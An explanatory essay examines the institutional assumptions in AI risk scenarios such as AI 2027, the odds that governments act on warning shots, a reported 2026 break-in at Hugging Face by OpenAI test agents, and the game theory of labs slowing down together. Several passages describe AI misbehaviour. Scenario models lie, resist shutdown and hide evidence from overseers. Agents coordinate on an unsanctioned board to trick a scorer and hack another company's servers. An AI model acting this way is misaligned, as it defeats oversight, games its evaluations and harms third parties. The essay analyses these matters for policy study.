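# Testing the institutional assumptions in AI risk scenarios

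## What AI risk scenarios assume about governments, companies and markets

An AI risk scenario is a written account of a sequence of events through which the development of advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe or narrowly avoid it. Part of each scenario concerns how fast AI systems improve and whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. The rest concerns what organisations do, such as whether a president orders a halt and whether rival companies obey the order or sue.

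A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. A scenario follows one path in detail, and every added detail lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true (0.8 to the tenth power). In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has co-written one such scenario, agrees that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that detail gives people a specific hypothesis to work through, even an unlikely one. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has a different reason for writing scenarios, and for writing several. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which explicitly makes no prediction about dates, Barak points out that a remedy for one bad outcome can worsen another. For instance,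 restricting powerful models to a few trusted users makes misuse harder but concentrates power in those users.

### Four terms

An *institutional assumption* is a claim, stated or unstated, about how a government, company, court or market will behave in a scenario. One example is the prediction that the US government would launch a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* still listed this prediction as open in 2026.

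A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would change the scenario's outcome or the plan built on it. For example, a plan to slow AI by treaty usually depends on each side being able to detect the other's cheating. The term comes from assumption-based planning, a method for testing plans.

A *scope condition* is something that must be true for a theory's prediction to apply. People often overlook these conditions because they have never varied. Barak states one explicitly in arguing that voters would not tolerate a permanent economic underclass "as long as we retain our democratic system of governance".

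*Regime change* is the replacement of a state's governing rules, or of the coalition that enforces them, as when communist parties in Eastern Europe lost their monopoly on power in 1989. A US election that gives the presidency to the other party under the same constitution is only a change of administration.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how many institutional assumptions a single scenario can contain. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The story, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

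OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but is misaligned, because training has left it with goals that differ from those in the company's written specification. The safety team finds worrying signs but no proof. In October an insider leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, and the story splits on that decision.

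In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's leaders settle for quick fixes, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. China's leader, now frightened, offers large concessions for a pause treaty. Most of the American public favours talks, but the president sees no reason to stop while the United States is winning. Officials and generals then give Agent-5 more and more authority. In 2030, a joint successor to the American and Chinese systems kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

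In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the private channel between copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the system lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is easier to read but weaker, speeding up research 20-fold compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The order effectively closes the AI projects of the five trailing US companies and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Talks with China in December 2027 produce nothing, and the two countries reach a treaty only in July 2028, after their AI systems have bargained with each other directly.

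Removing the steps one at a time shows which of them are load-bearing.

| Step | Who has to act | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety memo reaches the press (both endings) | An employee and a newspaper | The decision probably stays with company leaders, who fear that pausing alone would hand China the lead |
| The committee votes to slow down (slowdown) | Executives and officials | The story turns into the race ending |
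| Rival companies accept the merger (slowdown) | The heads of five US companies | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power, not five times, and its US rivals keep racing |
| The president rejects China's offer (race) | The US president | The two countries could pause before officials come to depend on Agent-5 |
| Committee members refrain from seizing power (slowdown) | Executives and officials | Humans keep control of AI, but a handful of them rule everyone else |
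| Congress sends payments to displaced workers (slowdown) | Congress | The ending stays the same |

The vote is the plainest case, because one ending becomes the other if two of the ten members change sides. The merger is easier to overlook. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, it is politically and legally possible because the rival companies' leaders cooperate. They file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computing power, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. If one of them instead went to court and won a six-month delay, that could prevent the ending, because OpenBrain has just given up its lead by retraining a weaker model and regains it in the story through sheer computing power.

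The slowdown ending also deserves less belief than the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They included the cooperative steps in the slowdown ending because a good outcome needed them, which is weaker evidence that anyone would take those steps. They also warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

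AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, deliberately changes some of these assumptions. In it, Steven Veld gives OpenBrain two American rivals that trail it by only one month, and lets Agent-4 resist being shut down. The US government is also somewhat more competent. When an AI system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, Congress requires companies to submit their most advanced models for national-security evaluation and votes $1.5 billion for safety research. In late October 2027 the president orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4, but Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The government does what the slowdown ending requires, but the danger continues because the shutdown order doesn't reach every copy.

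### What the authors have revised

Most of the revisions since April 2025 concern dates. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they then moved autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to 2034. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. It projected that, at that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in computing power and staff slows.

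The estimates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimates slightly earlier still.

None of this tests the votes, the merger or the refusal of China's offer. The 65 percent figure covers predictions for 2025, and the story's large political decisions fall in late 2027. The dates can also depend on unstated guesses about institutions. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that adapted the group's models, expected superhuman coders to arrive later than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, partly because it expected commercial incentives and government intervention to cause delays.

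*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, made the largest institutional change by setting out what the group thinks ought to happen. As Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway acceleration, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants all major powers in the deal, and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. It is consistent to recommend something one does not expect, but the plan depends most on a kind of deal that human diplomats fail to reach in both endings of *AI 2027*, which the same people wrote with the aim of being accurate.

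### Three assumptions in their holders' words

Scenario writers state their institutional assumptions more fully than most people do. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, gave a short version in an interview that PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) dates to 5 June 2025. Asked about the chance that AI destroys civilisation, Pichai spoke of "a self-modulating aspect", meaning that humanity can solve a problem if it collectively puts its mind to it. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai added, "I have a lot of faith in humanity rising up to meet that moment." Press accounts also show this faith, but they have Pichai calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high", whereas the transcript has a tangled sentence that could mean the opposite.

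Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) offer a more careful version in *From AGI to ASI*, which lists deliberate slowdown among seven possible bottlenecks on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. They read opinion research as implying "a willingness to trade capability growth for risk reduction if salient harms occur". They argue that large accidents or credible near misses could shift public preferences, liability rules and regulation until further scaling becomes politically or commercially infeasible. But they add that military and economic competition rewards states that adopt powerful technology, and may override the pressure to slow down. Their evidence is about what the public says it would accept, and surveys can't establish whether a government would act on that while a rival is catching up.

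The simplest market assumption is that customers will not buy unsafe AI, so companies will not sell it. *Why AI Safety Should Be For-Profit* defends a broader form, in which companies act because of "the financial consequences of unsafe products", including lawsuits, fines, lost staff and nervous investors. It argues that if safety can become a real business, "the profit motive will do more for safety than altruism ever could". Its model is cybersecurity, where a large industry grew as breaches became expensive. Lawsuits and fines need courts and regulators, so this assumption is partly about government. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) takes a middle position, that AI companies have the same incentives to develop responsibly as other companies, but weaker ones.

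### "Nobody will respond" is an assumption too

A pessimist who writes a scenario in which governments do nothing is also making a prediction about governments. The race ending contains several such predictions, and critics call the habit of making them without argument "sleepwalk bias". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, at least offer observations. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a supplement to their book, they describe policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. As of August 2025, they saw no serious response from any government.

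Those observations explain inaction at one moment, but they do not show that it will last. An adviser told the two writers that most of Congress did not believe the companies were really working on superintelligence. This disbelief was one reported cause of the inaction, and a single frightening demonstration might quickly change it. Barak notes that governments reacted fast to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and suspects that AI may resemble climate change because it is diffuse and politically contested. Both optimists and those who predict paralysis have to say which of the two cases AI resembles, and why.

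### Writing an assumption so that it can fail

Both kinds of belief can be tested once they are written as "if these conditions hold, this actor will do this by this time." The next step is to check which of those conditions never varied in the past cases that make the belief seem reasonable. If every patient in a drug trial is under 40, the data cannot show what the drug does at 70, however large the trial. Likewise, a hundred cases of governments responding well to danger cannot show whether they would have done so without a condition that was present in all hundred.

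In this form, Pichai's remark might say that if an AI catastrophe becomes likely, and the people able to prevent it can see that, governments and companies will act together before it is too late. The remark itself contains no deadline, and adding one makes the claim much more demanding. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the memo leaks in October 2027 and December is probably the last month in which humans could still have regained control, which leaves about two months. Past emergencies have also largely left untested the condition that people can see the danger, since a virus, for example, does not choose which evidence reaches officials. In the scenario, Agent-5 works out what would make the Oversight Committee stop and makes sure that nothing of the kind appears.

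The claim that society will trade capability for safety can be stated as a conditional: if AI causes a harm that the public notices and blames on AI, a government will cap further progress before the next large jump in ability. People who tell a pollster they would accept slower progress give up nothing by saying so, and they answer when no foreign rival is two months behind. Both circumstances would change by the time a government had to decide whether to impose a cap.

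The assumption that markets will correct unsafe AI depends on more conditions than the others. If buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, suffer the harm themselves and have an alternative, they will refuse the unsafe system, and the company will fix it before the next release. The system must also be for sale, a condition that usually goes unstated because it seems obvious. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never sells Agent-4 but uses it for its own research, so no customer can refuse it.

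## Whether governments will act on a warning

A *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt a response. Scenarios that end well often depend on one. The warning shot in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a leaked memo, while Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind envision a large accident or a credible near miss. Both accounts assume that a government may see the warning and do enough about it.

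To respond adequately to a warning, a state has to notice the danger, attribute it to the right cause, have the legal authority to act, find the political will to use that authority, and act effectively while there is still time. Even if each of these five conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all five is only about 33 percent. In practice, the conditions aren't always met in this order, since a legislature with enough will can create the authority it lacks.

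Warning signs are hard for governments to notice because AI companies run their most capable systems on their own computers, and officials learn about these systems mostly from the companies. A system that hides its behaviour, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, may give no warning.

Attribution means working out whose system caused the harm and why. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an incident mainly influences people who have already thought about what it would mean, and several warnings have failed because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. *Preparing for a warning shot* urges people to plan for ambiguous incidents in particular, and finds that almost nobody is doing so.

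A government may lack legal authority because a law covers products on sale but not those a company uses internally, or because officials can make requests but not give orders. Political will can fail when a foreign rival is close behind or an election is near. A government with both authority and will can still act too late or do the wrong thing. Alarm about AI does not always make governments cautious. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment", as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). That July, Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for AI data centres.

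### Sleepwalk bias, and the case against relying on warnings

*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Schubert gives two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it, and people confuse predictions ("this will happen") with warnings ("this will happen unless we act"). As a result, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks like a prediction that was wrong. Schubert's claim is about forecasters' average error, and he does not say that humanity always acts in time.

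Schubert's best example is the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments repaired them beforehand, and little went wrong. Some countries that spent far less on repairs also had little trouble, so it is unclear how much the repairs prevented. But the bug was unusually easy on all five links. Everyone knew the date, programmers could find the fault in the code, and the owners of the systems needed nobody's permission to fix it. No industry profited from leaving it alone, and there were years to do the work.

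Schubert later added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is hard to observe, or it is unclear whether it will happen at all.
- People can see it, but voters care more about other things.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way of a joint response.
- The technical problem turns out to be harder than people first thought.

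Schubert tentatively puts human-level AI under the second of these, and one can make a case for all five. In *AI 2027*, people have about two months to react while an American company and a Chinese one race each other. So sleepwalk bias is a good reason to discount pessimism about disasters in general, but a weaker one when it comes to AI. One reader also objected that nobody had taken a representative sample of past predictions and checked how they turned out. Without such a sample, each side can pick its examples, and other readers cited the First World War, which broke out after more than a month of diplomacy.

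*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Nate Soares, 2022) makes the opposing case. In early 2021, Soares had told people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. The test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly in order to study it. COVID-19 had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and in Soares's view only a handful of researchers had an interest in continuing the work. Yet no global ban was in sight, and the US government was still funding the research. With AI, enormous interests favour rushing ahead, and the argument for danger is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to do better with AI therefore has to explain what will have changed.

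Readers replied that COVID-19 was a single example. They pointed to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks and to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. One reader, who works on institutional reform, noted that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major law. Another, in Britain, had found pandemic policy easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that governments would have to perform better on AI than any government ever has, so past successes do not settle the matter.

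Much of this dispute is about how large a response AI needs. The example of 2001 can reassure people who think incident reports and some compulsory testing would be enough. But no government has yet done anything comparable to stopping the development of more powerful systems, so the example can't reassure people who think the world has to do that.

The gain-of-function example has also changed since 2022. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That is much less than a global ban, and it came five years after the pandemic began. But scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, and the administration that issued the order blamed a laboratory. This suggests that uncertainty about the virus's origin was a large part of why governments had not done more.

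### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks largely on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, and had left some of its usual safeguards off for the test.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had placed in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.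 An unreleased prototype accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reported no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI (2026) later reported that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The break-in was therefore close to what people hope for in a warning shot: strange and alarming behaviour, a clear record of it and no injuries.

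Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to raise the alarm. It stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. Reuters found that the agents had operated for over a week before OpenAI realised what had happened, and that the FBI already knew of the intrusion by then (Paganini, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, 2026). OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

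Officials heard about the July activity because it reached another company's servers. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider would have had anything to report. That is a serious gap, because people worry most about a system misbehaving inside the company that built it.

It took days to find out whose agents they were, and the reasons for their behaviour remained in dispute for longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported calls for a slowdown in Washington, Berlin and London, but also quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who said of some of the accounts that "the front door was left open". On that reading, the lesson is to configure servers properly. METR and Redwood's evidence supports a more worrying reading, since hundreds of agents pursued a trivial goal by means their developer had not authorised. Both readings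 can be correct, but they call for different laws.

An official who wanted to settle the question would have had little independent evidence. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all of their data came from a single week. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong complained that the investigators could not query the prototype. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the attack, to get through the transcripts in time, and at least one of its summaries played down behaviour that METR considered plainly malicious. OpenAI twice invited the team back for more data, but one reader still wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation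 Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies would not grant it. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let outsiders investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Washington's response

The US government had begun to intervene before the break-in. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies can give national-security agencies access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release. The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

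Officials soon went further than the order. Later that month they asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, two people told CNBC. In the same story, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves releases. The administration finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said the public did not know,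 among other things, which models it covers.

A government can evidently do a lot without legal authority as long as companies cooperate. But all of these measures concern the release of models. OpenAI describes the prototype behind most of the July activity as an internal research model that it never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

After the break-in, Trump's public position went back and forth. On 14 September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By the end of the month he had signed an accord in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Trump has called it "morally binding".

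In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first official meeting, on 15 October. Members adopted a charter that gives them 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. They commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of them is to build a system through which companies report breaches and other incidents. The same week, the leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They did not discuss any new laws or rules.

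In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Two weeks later the White House published dates for the accord (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no date by which the auditors must finish.

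Forecasts of American policy based on Trump's remarks would have needed revising about once a month. The law changed much less, because the administration kept obtaining promises and declining to make rules. The new reporting system could make warnings more likely to be noticed if companies use it. It is hard to tell how much of this the July break-in caused, because Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own in the meantime.

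### What Congress had done by December

Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was proposing an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley a safety bill. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

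The proposals then became much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration on 4 December: SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues see as a formal version of what the administration already does. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

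SAFE AI comes closest to addressing the problem that the July break-in exposed. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, around Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would choose over its human programmers.

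Political will remains the larger obstacle. SAFE AI was still a discussion draft and had one Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves its chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

### California and the European Union

Governments with less influence over American AI companies have more explicit legal powers. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how the state implements it will matter well beyond California. The act requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or an injury, and the July break-in caused neither. A third is catastrophic harm, which can mean more than $1 billion in property damage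 without any casualties. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether agents that were trying to fool an automated scorer did this.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). This took four months, which is quick for a state lawsuit. A judgment could take years, but the evidence OpenAI has to hand over may become public sooner and help with attribution.

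The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

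The Commission may lack authority over some of the activity it is investigating. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts internal testing beyond the law's reach. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that agents acting on another company's live servers met that description, and OpenAI could answer that it never set up a test there. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have power over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released and accounted for a twentieth of the activity, but not over the unreleased prototype, which accounted for most of the rest.

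### How the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 failed

In late 2023, a forecaster had good reason to expect more from Washington. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett treated the order as a clear sign that society would give AI risk something close to the attention it deserves. More evidence followed when the United States launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and announced an international network of such institutes in autumn 2024. Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons.

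Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Later that year the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new work, including guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* overstates this change by calling it "dismantling" the institute, since the body survived and the SAFE AI bill would give it considerable powers. But for a time the institute's purpose was very different.

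An ordinary change of administration was enough to undo the forecasts because they relied on an unnoticed assumption that the president would keep wanting the policy. All the American evidence from 2023 and 2024 came from one administration, so it could not show what would happen under another. The executive order was especially vulnerable because the next president could cancel it with a signature. A law such as California's is harder to reverse.

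Trump's re-election does not explain every shift against AI regulation. Kraus points out that France turned against strict EU rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before that election, when it had its own promising AI company, Mistral. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed a major AI law in 2024 but by 2025 supported a federal moratorium on such state laws. In both cases, the leaders stayed in office and changed their minds as competition and the prospect of profit grew.

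By the end of June 2026, the administration had set up voluntary testing before release and was asking OpenAI to stagger a launch. This also contradicted the lesson many people had drawn from 2025, that the administration would leave frontier AI alone. The policy framework that the White House sent Congress earlier in 2026 had contained nothing about safety evaluation of the most advanced models, as the Technology Policy Institute complained. American policy had thus changed direction twice in about 18 months, the second time without an election.

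### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most scenarios in which a government intervenes assume that it makes developers more careful. The Pentagon did the opposite in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the episode showed every AI developer which safety commitments would survive political pressure.

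The courts have so far reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

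The dispute shows that the state can have ample authority and will to act, and use both against a developer's own restrictions. This doesn't mean the Pentagon would oppose every safety measure. Limits on surveillance and weapons differ from precautions against losing control of an AI system, and many people think that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use technology. The dispute may also help to explain why companies comply with requests that have no legal force, though no company has given it as a reason.

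The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But developers need that ability to correct dangerous flaws they discover in models already in use.

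## Whether AI companies will slow down together

AI companies could hold back even if governments act late or not at all. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable AI models without stopping development. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, pacing requires a presidential order and a merger. Many people in the industry hope instead that each company will slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same.

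In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal scholar Felstead (2025) quotes a common description of the obstacle, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. A company might believe this because it wants to race whatever its rivals do, or because it is willing to slow down but doubts that anyone will join it. Reassurance that others will slow down can persuade a company that has doubts, but not one that wants to race anyway.

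### Two games

Suppose two companies each choose between slowing down and racing, and neither knows what the other will choose. The payoffs below represent everything one company cares about, including profit and the risk of catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and only one of them differs between the two games.

| What the company does | Payoff if its rival slows | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
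| Slows down (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Races (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Races (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. Trust makes no difference, because a company that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

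In the assurance game, a company does best to slow down if its rival does too. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing is therefore better only if the company is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down. If both companies are less sure than that, they race, even though each would prefer that both slow down.

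The game the companies are playing depends on what they think they would win. A company that expects to control whatever it builds, and to dominate the market with it, might value winning at 5. If its leaders come to think that the winner will probably lose control of the system, a value of 3 is more realistic. A frightening incident or a large sum of money can therefore turn one game into the other.

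Outsiders can't observe these payoffs, and companies' statements about them are weak evidence. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to talk as if it were in an assurance game, because it gets the payoff of 5 only if it persuades its rival to slow down. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its payoffs than its statements are.

Adding companies makes agreement harder. Suppose there are four, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. Each company will then slow down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all three rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, it has to be about 87 percent sure of each one. If it is only 80 percent sure of each, the chance that all three slow down is 51 percent, so it races.

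### What inspection changes

Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a company that breaks an agreement by racing, early enough for its rival to start racing again. If they catch it, both companies get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that cheats while its rival slows then has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. This is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement if *d* is greater than one-third. When *d* is two-thirds, the expected payoff from cheating is 3, the same as in the assurance game.

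Inspection also protects the company that keeps its word. With a two-thirds chance of detection, the average payoff for slowing while the rival cheats rises from 0 to 4/3. A company then needs only 40 percent confidence that its rival will also slow down, compared with two-thirds in the original assurance game. These improvements depend on inspectors discovering the cheating before the cheater has built a decisive lead.

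### The antitrust problem

Companies could most obviously raise each other's confidence by signing an agreement, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without weighing either. A joint promise to delay AI models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

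Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers who hear of the failure pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated and met certain safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange this:

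- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure but without any express or implied agreement, the risk is small.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause when one of them fails a test, there is a considerable risk that a court would find it automatically illegal.
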